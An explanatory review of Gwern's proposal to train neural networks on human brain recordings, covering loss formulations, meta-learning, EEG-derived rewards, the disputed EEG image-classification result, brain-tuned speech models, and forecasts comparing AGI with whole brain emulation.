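# Gwern's "WBE and DRL": training AI to imitate human brain recordings

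## What does the essay propose, and how would it work?

Brain imitation learning is a proposed way to train artificial neural networks using recordings from human brains. A neural network is a program built from many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights, until the network's outputs come close to what its designers want. Designers normally supply text, images, labels or a score for each action. They would also supply recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at the same images or heard the same music, and the network would learn partly by matching those recordings.

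Gwern Branwen, the pseudonymous writer who runs the website Gwern.net, posted *WBE and DRL* in October 2018 on r/reinforcementlearning, a Reddit forum about machine learning. Gwern later expanded it on Gwern.net, where its list of related studies extends into 2019. Gwern credits starspawn0, a Reddit commentator, with drawing attention to this line of research a year earlier. *October 2018 News* (2018), the site's newsletter, links to the piece with the comment "a paradigm to keep an eye on". Gwern has kept collecting material, and the site's *‘brain imitation learning’ directory* now includes items from 2026.

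WBE stands for whole brain emulation, and DRL for deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding the actions it takes. "DRL" is a little misleading here, because most of the studies Gwern lists use supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples paired with the right answers.

### Between copying a brain and starting from scratch

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can do. Discussions of how to build it, when they mention the brain at all, tend to describe two routes. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, would scan one person's brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. De novo AI learns its abilities from data and experience and takes only loose inspiration from biology.

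Gwern calls this choice a false dichotomy. Emulation as usually discussed requires every neuron, or nearly every neuron, in large regions of a particular brain, and Gwern considers it in some ways the least efficient approach to AGI. Gwern suggests that much less than a whole brain might still be useful. Researchers could record from outside how brains respond to stimuli, without reconstructing individual neurons, and use the recordings as extra data to guide the training of an otherwise ordinary neural network. Gwern thought it plausible that a network trained this way would reach AGI long before any emulation did.

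The idea borrows from two established techniques, imitation learning and distillation. Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce what a demonstrator does. For example, a driving program can learn from how people steer. Distillation trains one network to match another. McClure and Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Representational Distance Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the common form, in which a small "student" network learns to give the same output as a larger "teacher" network. Other versions train the student to match the teacher's activations, the values of its internal units as it processes an input. In brain imitation learning, the teacher is a human brain, and its measured activity replaces the activations.

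Three kinds of recording recur in the essay. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in the brain. It locates activity precisely but slowly, because blood flow lags behind neural activity by seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, which gives precise timing but poor location. Eye tracking records where a person is looking, which is an outward sign of attention. Gwern groups it with the other two, although it does not measure the brain.

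Brain recordings could give image networks more information than the labels people usually train them with. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries at most about ten bits, while an fMRI scan of a person viewing the same picture gives readings from thousands of places in the visual cortex. Many of those readings are noise, but some reflect how the person's brain organizes what it sees. People can learn a new category from very few examples and apply it in unfamiliar settings, and Gwern hopes that a network with brain-like activations would pick up some of that ability. The essay poses this as a question and doesn't demonstrate it.

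Gwern treats each person's brain as one sample from a distribution of brains, and wants to capture the generic algorithm that every brain runs in a somewhat different way. Unlike a successful emulation, a network trained on recordings from a thousand people would not have any particular person's memories and character, and it would not need a complete scan of anyone's brain.

Gwern acknowledges that by 2018 the methods did not necessarily beat the best standard ones on any task, and suspected that a plainer approach with far more data would usually win. Gwern was impressed that the prototypes worked at all, though some of the listed studies later failed to hold up. Before seeing the results, Gwern would not have expected EEG signals to improve the classification of music or images. The essay's stated aim was to raise awareness of a neglected paradigm. It sketches each training scheme in only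 a sentence or two, but published work provides more detail.

### Adding a brain term to the loss

The most direct scheme changes the loss, which is the number that training tries to make smaller. For an image classifier the task loss, L_task, measures how wrong the labels are. Brain imitation adds a second term:

L = L_task + w × L_brain

Here L_brain measures the mismatch between the network's activations and the brain's, and w sets how much that mismatch counts. Setting w to zero gives ordinary training.

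Measuring the mismatch takes care because a network's units do not correspond one to one with neurons, or with voxels, the small blocks of tissue that an fMRI scanner measures. One option is to fit a formula that predicts each voxel from the network's units and to train the network on the prediction errors. McClure and Kriegeskorte point out that such a formula has many parameters, one for each pairing of a unit with a voxel. With 1,000 units and 5,000 voxels, there are five million parameters to fit from scarce brain data.

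Gwern also suggests the alternative of comparing representational similarity, which is how far two systems agree on which inputs are alike. This doesn't require knowing which unit in the network corresponds to which voxel in the brain scan. For each pair of images, one computes how different the brain's two responses are, does the same for the network, and penalizes the network where the two numbers differ.

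An invented example with three images shows the arithmetic. Suppose the dissimilarities, on a scale where 0 means identical, come out as follows.

| Pair of images | In the brain | In the network | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Cat and car | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The squared differences add up to 0.29, which is L_brain. If L_task is 1.0 and w is 0.5, the total loss is 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.29 = 1.145. The next training step adjusts the network to reduce that total. This tends to make its responses to the cat and the dog more similar to each other and less similar to its response to the car, while also reducing labeling errors. The labels alone don't include the information that a cat is more like a dog than like a car.

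McClure and Kriegeskorte use the same construction with three refinements. They average the squared differences instead of summing them, which would make L_brain about 0.097 in the example. They compare only a random sample of image pairs at each step, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. They also shrink the weight steadily to zero during training, so the teacher shapes the network early on and the task dominates by the end.

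The researchers used another artificial network as the teacher. In one test, the teacher had learned to read distorted handwritten digits, and a student trained to match its dissimilarities read ordinary digits significantly better than a network trained on labels alone. The researchers named a biological brain as a possible future teacher. The digit test supports the mechanism under favorable conditions, because the experimenters could read every unit of the teacher without noise, which nobody can do with a brain.

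### Learning from many people at once

People's brains differ, so a scheme that pools their recordings has to account for the differences. Gwern proposes meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Each person counts as a task. He names a particular method, MAML, which was introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017).

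MAML looks for a good starting point, a set of weights θ from which a little training goes a long way. Let Lᵢ be the mismatch between the network and the recordings of person i. The method alternates between two updates. It begins by adapting a temporary copy of the network to each person in the current batch, using some of that person's recordings:

θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which the mismatch rises fastest, so subtracting it makes the mismatch smaller. The number α is the size of the step. MAML then tests each adapted copy on recordings from the same person that it has held back, and uses the errors to improve the shared starting point:

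θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

The sum runs over the people in the batch, and β is another step size. This second update depends on how well the network does after it has adapted. A starting point that fits nobody especially well can therefore still score highly if one short round of training makes it fit any given person well.

Gwern's own loop is looser. Roughly, researchers show a set of images to a set of people and record their brains, train a "seed" network to match each person's recordings, take a gradient step in the seed network to reduce the loss, and repeat. As written, the loop omits the inner adaptation step, in which a copy of the network adapts to one person before the shared weights change, and it does not test the result on held-back recordings.

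The omission matters because it makes Gwern's loop amount to ordinary joint training, which minimizes the average loss over all the tasks. The same happens to Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML that trains on one task for several steps and then moves the starting point part of the way toward the result. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) shows that Reptile with only one inner step is equivalent to joint training.

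One example of how joint training can fail uses sine waves. Each task is to learn a wave with its own height and random horizontal shift. Over all possible shifts, the waves average to a flat line at zero, so a network trained to minimize the average loss learns that useless flat line. A meta-learned network also starts near the flat line, but its internal features are suited to learning waves, so after training on ten points from a new wave it reproduces the rest of the curve closely.

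Brains are surely less extreme than randomly shifted waves, and their responses to a picture do not cancel out completely, but the example shows why it matters whether the AI imitates an average brain or learns the generic algorithm. The essay is inconsistent about which it wants. Its opening summary describes the aim as imitating an average brain, while the body rejects the average in favor of the generic algorithm. The loop as written would produce the average, and it leaves out the step needed to get the generic algorithm.

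The higher visual cortex, which responds to whole objects and scenes, has a broadly similar layout from person to person. Areas that respond chiefly to faces, places, bodies, words or food sit in roughly the same positions, but their exact location, extent and finer preferences vary. *Meta-Learning an In-Context Transformer Model of Human Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) introduces BraInCoRL, a model that uses both the similarities and the differences. The researchers treated every voxel as a separate task and trained the model on scans of several people. Given some pictures and a new person's responses to them, the model can then produce, without further training, a formula for each voxel that predicts its response to pictures the person has not yet seen.

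Given a new person's responses to 100 pictures, BraInCoRL accounted for 13% and 15% of the variation in voxel responses in the two people for whom the paper gives detailed figures. A standard method fitted to the same data accounted for 7% and 8%, and models fitted to each person's responses to 9,000 pictures reached 18% and 19%. Training on other people's brain data therefore substituted for much of the extra scanning, which supports one premise of the essay, that a model with data from enough people could adapt quickly to a new one. BraInCoRL does not show the hoped-for benefit, though, because it predicts brain responses from the features of an existing image network and leaves that network no better at recognizing images.

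### Brain signals as reward, gaze as a guide

Gwern also proposes using brain activity as the reward in reinforcement learning. Designers of such systems often struggle to write down a reward that captures what they want. One remedy is to have people judge the system's behavior and turn their judgments into rewards. Gwern would read those judgments from the brain. The essay recommends this for things that are hard to label explicitly, such as moral judgments and feelings of safety or fairness.

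When people see something go wrong, their brains produce a characteristic response, the error-related potential, which EEG can record. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, notes that the signal's main advantage is being automatic, so an observer can give feedback without pressing a button or stopping to think.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, show how to turn the response into a number. A small network reads a stretch of EEG and estimates the probability p that the observer has just perceived an error. The reward from the human is then

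r_hf = 0.5 − p

and the robot learns from the total

r_total = r_env + α × r_hf

where r_env is the ordinary reward from the task, for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, and α sets the influence of the brain signal. If p is 0.8 and α is 0.3, the observer's reaction costs the robot 0.09. If p is 0.1, the robot gains 0.12. When the network cannot tell either way, p is near 0.5 and the brain signal adds almost nothing.

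They tested this on a simulated robot arm with seven joints that had to move an object past obstacles. The EEG came from an existing dataset of twelve people who had watched a real robot, so nobody was watching the simulated arm as it learned. With the task reward alone, the arm succeeded in 22% of attempts. The rate rose to 37% with α at 0.3 and fell to 14% with α at 0.5, where the arm had the fewest collisions but moved too cautiously to succeed often. The spread between runs was larger than any of these gaps, so the exact percentages are weak evidence. The pattern is still what one would expect from a noisy training signal, which helps in moderation. The EEG reader for each person was trained only on data from the other eleven, so error responses are apparently similar enough across people for a reader to work on someone new. This fits Gwern's interest in what brains share.

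The essay's simplest example is a network that learns to predict where a person looks while driving or playing a video game. People look at what matters in a scene, so the network can learn what to attend to from their gaze, without any reward, instead of by trial and error. *WBE and DRL* lists several such projects, including Atari-HEAD, a dataset by Zhang and colleagues (2019) of people's eye movements and play in Atari games, and a system by Klerke and colleagues (2016) that got better at shortening sentences by learning to predict readers' gaze. Gaze, like moral judgment, suits this purpose because people do it well but cannot explain how.

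### Choosing the network's design

In the schemes so far, brain data change what a network learns, but they could also help choose its architecture, meaning its layout of layers and connections. Engineers can automate that choice with a search program that generates many candidate designs, trains each one briefly and keeps the most promising. Gwern proposes searching for designs whose activations, after training, resemble those of human brains shown the same data. The essay also suggests that fMRI could push a network toward the brain's division into specialized regions.

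Bashivan, Tensen and DiCarlo (2018), in *Teacher Guided Architecture Search*, had built such a program a few months before the essay. It gives each candidate the score

P + α × TG

where P is the candidate's performance after brief training and TG, for "teacher guidance", is its similarity to a teacher. To compute TG the program works out the dissimilarities between images in every layer of the candidate, finds the layer that best matches each recorded layer of the teacher, and averages the matches.

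The gain comes from evaluating candidate networks earlier in training. A half-trained network performs poorly whatever its eventual quality, but its internal features may already be developing well. With a strong artificial network as teacher, the program could evaluate candidates about as well after two passes through the training images as it could after twenty passes using performance alone.

The researchers then replaced the artificial teacher with recordings from 296 sites in the visual cortex of two macaque monkeys that had viewed 5,760 images. The search tried 1,000 designs, training each for only a fifth of one pass through the training images. Once fully trained, the best design misclassified 32.5% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. This was a modest improvement over the 34.4% error of the design found by a search guided by performance alone.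 On a smaller set of images, however, the monkey-guided search did worse than one guided by the artificial teacher. Bashivan and colleagues attributed this partly to how little of the brain they could observe.

Brain data plays a much smaller role here than in the other schemes. It only helps to choose the network's design, and the network then learns its weights from labeled images in the usual way.

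### Where the recordings would come from

All four schemes need far more data than researchers had in 2018. Gwern expected the data to arrive, for reasons that had little to do with AGI. According to the essay, the precision and resolution of brain imaging had been growing exponentially for decades, and starspawn0 often pointed to Mary Lou Jepsen, an engineer developing new imaging devices. Deep learning was also making brain signals easier to decode. Gwern thought this could create a feedback loop in which a better brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads brain activity into a computer, would supply data for better networks, which would in turn improve the interface.

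A BCI might also give ordinary people a reason to record their brain activity. Gwern imagines one that stores a reader's brain activity alongside each document. If the reader half remembered an article a year later, the thought would produce similar activity, and the device would bring up the text. These recordings would pair brain activity with the material that caused it, which is what the training schemes require.

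Virtual reality was the nearer prospect for collecting data. Makers of consumer headsets planned to add eye tracking so that the display could save computing power by drawing fine detail only where the wearer was looking. Gwern thought a researcher could start collecting gaze data with a headset costing about $500 and a few lines of code, and that hundreds of thousands or millions of players could provide thousands of hours of it for free.

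That forecast applies much better to gaze data than to brain recordings. Eye tracking can spread as a by-product of games, but fMRI still requires a person to lie in a scanner. The Natural Scenes Dataset, which BraInCoRL uses and describes as the largest of its kind, comes from eight people who each viewed up to about 10,000 images. Only four of them completed all their scans.

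## Does training on brain recordings improve AI systems?

Researchers who train networks on brain recordings have two goals that are easy to confuse. One is to improve AI, so that a network recognizes pictures or speech more accurately than it would have without the recordings. The other is to build a better model of the brain, which they measure by how accurately they can predict people's brain activity from the network's activations (brain alignment). Gwern's proposal depends on the first goal. Training a network on brain responses usually makes it better at predicting them, but that alone does not make it better at anything else.

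When training on brain recordings improves an AI system, the improvement may have little to do with the brain, because almost any extra training signal can help a weak network. The most informative experiments therefore compare brain recordings with scrambled recordings, or with a source of the same information that is easier to obtain. So far, real recordings have worked better than scrambled ones, but not clearly better than the best alternatives.

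### Letting the brain pick the clearest examples

One study on Gwern's list used fMRI to decide which training pictures should count most. In *Using human brain activity to guide machine learning*, Fong, Scheirer and Cox (2018) took existing scans of one adult who had viewed 1,386 photographs. For each of four categories (people, animals, buildings and food), they trained a classifier to tell from activity in the higher visual cortex whether the person was looking at something in that category. They used the classifier's confidence, between 0 and 1, as the photograph's weight. They then trained a second classifier on the photographs themselves and penalized it more for mistakes on those with high weights.

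The ordinary penalty for a picture is max(0, 1 − z), where z is positive if the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. The weighted penalty is

max(0, (1 − z) × (1 + c))

If z is 0.2, the ordinary penalty is 0.8. If the brain classifier was 90% confident that the person was seeing an animal, the penalty rises to 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52. The reasoning is that a picture which evokes a typical "animal" response is probably a clear example of an animal, so a mistake on it should carry a larger penalty. After training, the second classifier needs only the pictures.

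The weighted classifiers were significantly more accurate than unweighted ones in all four categories (p < 0.01). The gains were large when the classifiers used an older, hand-designed description of the edges in each picture, and smaller when they used features from AlexNet, a neural network already trained on ImageNet. Fong and colleagues suggest that AlexNet's features already contain some of the information in the weights.

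The choice of brain region also mattered. Weights from an area that responds to bodies helped most with people and animals, and weights from an area that responds to places helped with buildings. This suggests that the weights carried some information from the brain. But the data came from one person, and only 646 of the photographs were clear enough to use for the weights. There is also a simpler explanation for part of the gain. Since c is the confidence that a picture belongs to the category, it tends to be high for animals and low for everything else. The weighting therefore also penalized the classifier more for missing an animal than for raising a false alarm. Giving every animal picture the same extra weight would have shown how much the brain data contributed, but the study compared its method only with no weighting.

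### The dispute over EEG and image recognition

A more striking result on the list did not hold up. *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (Spampinato et al., 2016) recorded EEG from six people as they viewed 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 categories. A network given about half a second of EEG identified the category correctly 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The paper then trained an image classifier to predict, from each photograph, the numerical code the EEG network had produced for it, and presented the result as the first computer vision system driven by brain signals.

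The problem was that each person saw all 50 pictures of a category in one 25-second block. Voltages on the scalp drift slowly for reasons unrelated to what a person is seeing, so recordings from the same block resemble each other. The researchers had put some recordings from each block in the training set and others in the test set. The network could therefore score well by recognizing the block, without detecting anything about the picture.

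Li, Johansen and colleagues tested this explanation in *Training on the test set?* (2018). On the original data, three of their classifiers could name the category at least 90% of the time from a single millisecond of EEG, which is far too short to show how the brain processes a picture. They also repeated the experiment with a new volunteer. Their best classifiers were almost always right when the pictures came in blocks, but none did better than chance when the same pictures came in mixed order. When the researchers gave each mixed-order block a label unrelated to its pictures, accuracy returned to nearly 100%, because the classifiers were identifying when the recording took place.

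Li and colleagues also tested whether the image classifier needed EEG. They replaced the EEG codes with a random code for each of the 40 categories, adding noise to imitate differences between people and pictures. The resulting classifier did as well or better. The codes only had to be similar for pictures in the same category, and the ordinary labels already contained that information. This objection would apply even if the EEG had no drift.

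The original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They conceded that slow drift had inflated the 83% figure. After filtering out the drift, they reached about 50%, still far above chance. Li and colleagues had reached only about 30% on the same data, using the original classifier with their own filters. Palazzo and colleagues blamed the new volunteer's recording session, which lasted more than 23 minutes without reported breaks, compared with about four minutes for each original session. They argued that a long session makes people inattentive and leaves mostly drift in the EEG.

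They supported this with recordings from the blank screens between blocks. Drift would continue while the screen was blank, yet their classifiers did only slightly better than chance on these recordings, which is decent evidence that drift was weaker in their data than in the replication. But when they ran their own mixed-order experiment, accuracy on the true categories was also at chance. They argue that mixing the categories suppresses the signals a classifier needs. They acknowledge that both teams' experiments were small, and it is still unclear how much of the 50% reflects perception.

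In a comment under the original Reddit post, Gwern accepted that, for this reason, some of the listed papers' results might not be real, but still considered the idea sound. Earlier in the same discussion, Gwern had said it was unfair to expect record-breaking results from a field that had received so little effort, and compared it to deep learning in 2008. That is a reasonable defense of weak results, but it is less convincing for the EEG result, because Gwern had named better image classification from EEG as one of the surprises that made the field worth watching.

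### Animal recordings and robust vision

Electrodes and microscopes can record individual neurons in animals, which gives much cleaner data than EEG. Researchers have used such recordings to make image networks more robust. Ordinary networks often fail when a picture contains random noise or adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations chosen to cause a mistake. People and monkeys cope much better, so a network that imitates their visual systems might too.

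*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long review of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, collects the main results. In all the experiments below, researchers trained networks to classify images and used neural data as an additional constraint.

| Recordings | Use in training | Test | Gain over an ordinary network, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 neurons in mouse early visual cortex | Match which images the neurons treat as similar | Small grayscale pictures with random noise | 12.9 to 22.5 |
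| 188 neurons in macaque higher visual cortex | Match which images the neurons treat as similar | Adversarial changes | 9.6 to 20.9 |
| 102 neurons in macaque early visual cortex | Build a first processing stage that behaves like these neurons | Strong adversarial changes | 18.1 to 37.1 |
| 458 neurons in macaque early visual cortex | Predict the neurons' responses as a second task | Corrupted pictures | 9.0 |

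These gains in AI performance are real, and they appear across two species, several networks and several ways of using the data. But the comparison is weak because, as Mineault and colleagues point out, most of the studies they survey measure the brain-guided network against an ordinary one that nobody had tried to make robust. Engineers already have a better defense, adversarial training, which trains the network on altered pictures until they no longer cause mistakes.

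The roadmap compares the two methods in simulations where an artificial network stands in for the brain. Adversarial training first produced a robust teacher. Students then trained on MNIST-1D, an artificial dataset of simple one-dimensional patterns, and were tested on adversarially altered examples. With the smallest training set, accuracy was as follows.

| Training of the student | Accuracy under attack |
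|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels, plus matching the teacher's representational similarity | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

The student that matched the teacher gained much of the teacher's robustness from unaltered examples alone, which supports the mechanism Gwern proposed. But adversarial training worked better still, and combining the two added at most one point. Engineers could get a similar improvement by roughly doubling the computing power they use for adversarial training, according to the paper's estimate.

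Like the digit test described earlier, this simulation had a noise-free teacher. When the authors repeated it with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and added noise to the activations, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. One remedy is to train a separate network to predict the neurons' responses and use its cleaner predictions in place of the raw recordings. The authors still see only a "rather narrow" direct path from neural data to robust networks, and are more hopeful that understanding how brains achieve robustness will inspire new algorithms. The recordings in these studies show how neurons respond to normal pictures, but researchers have little data on how they respond to adversarial ones.

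Some of the benefits may not require brain recordings. Asking people may be enough to teach a network, for example, that a cat is more like a dog than like a car. The roadmap describes a project that asked people which pictures looked most alike, trained a model to imitate their answers, and used it to label many more pictures. Large vision models trained on those labels learned better from few examples and coped better with unfamiliar kinds of images. Gwern hoped to get these abilities from brain data. In another project, people clicked on the important parts of pictures. Networks trained to focus on those parts resisted some adversarial changes better, and their activations became more like those of neurons in the higher visual cortex.

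### Brain-tuning speech models

The strongest evidence from human recordings comes from speech. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) further trained each of three existing speech models: Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes incoming sound. They used fMRI scans of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a radio show and podcast.

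Brain-tuning drops the task loss and uses only the brain term. The researchers added a layer that turns the model's activations into a prediction for every voxel, and trained the model to reduce the squared errors:

L = Σᵥ (predicted response of voxel v − measured response of voxel v)²

The researchers kept only the voxels that responded consistently each time a person heard the same story, which left 30,000 to 50,000 per person. They trained a separate version of each model on each person's scans. This training used only 6.4 hours of data, less than 0.7% of the audio that Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT were originally trained on.

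Brain alignment in the regions that process meaning rose by about 30% for Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, but not significantly for Whisper. More relevantly, the models got better at five of the six ordinary speech tasks that the researchers tested: transcribing speech, identifying speech sounds, recognizing single words, matching a spoken request to one of 46 actions, and telling apart three types of test sentence. On the sixth, recognizing emotions, one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse.

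Moussa and colleagues ran better controls than most of the earlier studies:

- Training on scrambled scans, which paired each stretch of audio with the response to a different stretch, generally made the models worse than they had been at the start.
- Training on the story audio alone made almost no difference.
- Training on the activations of a much larger speech model helped somewhat, but generally less than the brain scans did.
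- Training on the activations of Llama 2, a large text model, was slightly better than brain-tuning on the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most.

The first two controls show that the gains depended on the match between the story and the brain's response. The last control makes the practical case for brain recordings much weaker. Speech models learn from sound and tend to be poor at meaning, and both a brain and a text model can supply some of the missing information. The text model used here, though old by current standards, does so without a scanner or noisy recordings, and for any amount of audio.

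Gains also shrank as the speech models grew. The brain-tuned version of HuBERT performed almost as well as an ordinary version more than three times its size, so brain data partly made up for having a small model. Similarly, weaker image features gained more in Fong's experiment. But gains increased with the amount of brain data, so larger datasets might still help larger models.

A follow-up study, *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025), tested Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT layer by layer. In the original models, the middle layers were best at identifying speech sounds and sentence types, and performance dropped toward the last layers. After brain-tuning, the last layers were best. Brain-tuning did not meaningfully improve single-word recognition, perhaps because the original models were already good at it. The 2024 study averaged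 most of its scores across all layers, so part of its reported improvement probably comes from repairing weak late layers. A user could avoid some of that weakness by using the original model's middle layers.

The other study, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025), trained one model on several people's brain recordings, which is closer to what Gwern had in mind. It used three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories, and trained the model on each person's response in turn. This worked better than training on the average of the three responses, perhaps because averaging discards useful information.

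Most of the benefits were in predicting brain activity. The new model needed only about a fifth as much data from a new person to match the original model's brain alignment, and with all the data its alignment was up to 50% higher. It also better predicted the brain activity of 16 people from a different dataset. Moussa and Toneva tested AI performance on only two tasks, which involved speech sounds and sentence types. Scores on these improved steadily with more brain data, and with 16 hours of scanning from each of three people they matched those of a model trained on Llama 2's activations.

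There is less evidence that training on brain recordings improves text models. Mineault and colleagues report that one attempt to train large language models on fMRI scans of people making moral decisions did not improve the models, possibly because there was too little data.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning remains the least tested part of the proposal. Much of the relevant work uses signals from outside the brain. The *‘brain imitation learning’ directory* includes a 2020 project by Thammineni and colleagues that used players' gaze to improve imitation learning in Atari games, a successor to the kind of work Atari-HEAD was meant to support. It also includes *Visceral Machines* (2018), in which McDuff and Kapoor used physiological responses as a reward to make agents more averse to risk. Success with these signals is weak evidence that a network can learn from brain recordings.

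EEG studies come closer. Several 2017 papers in the directory examine how an observer's brain responds to a robot's successes and errors, but the robot must also learn from those responses. The simulated robot arm described earlier did learn from error signals, but the EEG provided only a judgment of each action, much as a person pressing a button would. It did not show the robot how a person would plan the movement.

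Researchers have also scanned people playing Atari games, other video games and driving simulators, and compared their brain activity with the activations of networks trained on similar tasks by reinforcement learning. These comparisons test whether the brain activity and activations are alike, but don't use the brain data to improve the networks. As of 2024, Mineault and colleagues knew of no attempt to train a model on such recordings. They propose doing so with games that require planning and cooperation, such as Minecraft, Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi, and recording each player for more than ten hours to compensate for noise in the recordings.

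## Would imitating brains bring AGI sooner?

Gwern's forecast in *WBE and DRL*, that a brain-imitating network could reach AGI long before any emulation, rests on four premises:

1. Deep learning is already powerful without any help from brain data.
2. Emulation has two large costs, scanning a whole brain and then running it on a computer.
3. Recordings of parts of many brains will become available well before a complete scan of any one brain.
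4. Those partial recordings can guide the training of an ordinary network.

Gwern said more about partial recordings in a 2020 comment on the online forum LessWrong, comparing brain data to the text on which OpenAI had pretrained its language model GPT-3. GPT-3 learned general patterns from a huge amount of text and could then pick up new tasks from a few examples. Gwern suggested that the connections and activity of human brains likewise contain knowledge of the world and the algorithms of general intelligence, so a network pretrained on them would start with a large advantage.

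Gwern also asks anyone who doubts this what everyone is doing with the data from partial brain scans, if not using it to help AI. Researchers will spend decades on these expensive scans, working up from insect-sized pieces to whole monkey brains, before they scan a complete human brain.

Brain data has uses besides AI. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists basic science and the testing of psychiatric and neurological treatments among the motives for emulation research. Some companies just want to read brain signals. The startup Hemispheric raised $52 million for a model that does so from outside the head (Dina, 2026, *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M*). Researchers and companies can therefore collect costly brain data for decades without advancing AI much.

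The forecast is that AGI will arrive before emulation and that brain data will help it arrive. Gwern's first premise supports the first claim but weakens the second, because the better deep learning works by itself, the sooner AGI is likely to come and the less brain data can add.

### How far off is emulation?

To emulate a brain, researchers need to know how its neurons connect and how they behave. According to the online summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, complete wiring diagrams exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000. The largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail is about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the whole.

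A wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain, either. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong post, researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for nearly four decades and still have no faithful emulation of the worm. Most existing models also leave out the rules by which connections change over hours and days, so they cannot form lasting memories.

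In 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives the emulation's size as more than 125,000 neurons. That is about 90% of the fly's neurons, less than the 95% that Zanichelli and colleagues require for a whole brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly 700,000 times as many as Eon's model.

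The costs are also still high. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's tracing of the neurons. AI is quickly reducing the need for that labor, so progress in emulation depends on progress in AI.

The LessWrong post estimates that scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would cost about $100 billion. An improved version of a newer method, which swells the tissue until the connections are visible under light microscopes, might cost about $4 billion. Running the emulation at human speed would take about 20,000 H100s, a common AI chip, and cost $40,000 an hour. The author worked with an AI model and calls many of these figures rough, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor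 for emulation to be competitive with other AI.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) puts human emulation "likely a few decades away". The LessWrong author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. The author thinks emulation would take at least another year even with AGI's help, because growing neurons for experiments and preparing brain tissue take time no matter how intelligent the AI is. The forecast that AGI will come before emulation therefore looks strong, and it would be just as strong if brain recordings contributed nothing to AGI.

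### Using pooled data to upload people

Gwern has since proposed a way to make emulation cheaper. *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* (2023) starts from the problem that brain data comes in fragments. One mouse provides recordings of single neurons, another provides EEG, and a third provides slices of its wiring. Gwern would train one large network on all of it, labeling each fragment with the brain region and the individual it came from. (An AUNN is a design of Gwern's in which a network learns to reproduce any item in a dataset from the item's index number.)

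The network would have a module for each brain region, and the modules would pass numerical summaries to one another. Training would push each module to match the detailed data from its region, and push all of them together to produce the right whole-brain signals, such as EEG. Once scientists had a good enough simulation of a region, they could replace that region's module with it.

To upload a particular person, researchers would start with this shared model and scan only the regions that most distinguish that person from everyone else. As the shared model improved, they would need to scan less. Emulation would then no longer require a whole-brain scan, so the gap between AGI and the first upload could shrink.

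Whether imitating brains would bring AGI sooner depends on how much of a person the shared model could infer. Gwern thinks people's brains overlap enormously, and puts the difference between two people at a few million letters of DNA and "a few megabytes of personal history". The LessWrong author thinks a vast amount of what makes a brain individual comes from a lifetime of experience, and that only a scan of the brain's connections could recover it. Gwern also admits to "furiously handwaving" about how to train the modules on whole-brain signals.

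### Can artificial networks use what brains contain?

Alex Mennen, whose LessWrong post prompted Gwern's 2020 comment, doubted that better brain imaging would help AI much without better models of neurons. Evolution fitted the brain's architecture to the behavior of real neurons. Artificial neurons behave quite differently, so engineers may do better with their own designs. But Mennen conceded that training a network to imitate the brain's activity, without copying its architecture, might avoid this mismatch.

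The objection therefore applies mainly to using brain data to choose a network's design. The speech experiments support Mennen's concession, because fMRI scans improved models whose architecture was designed without them.

A commenter on the original Reddit post, theonlyduffman, thought the recordings were too coarse and unreliable. A model that reproduces blurry activity patterns might learn some associations, but it would miss the logic of how the brain works and could not do much difficult reasoning about new problems. The commenter was willing to bet that better imaging would not change this.

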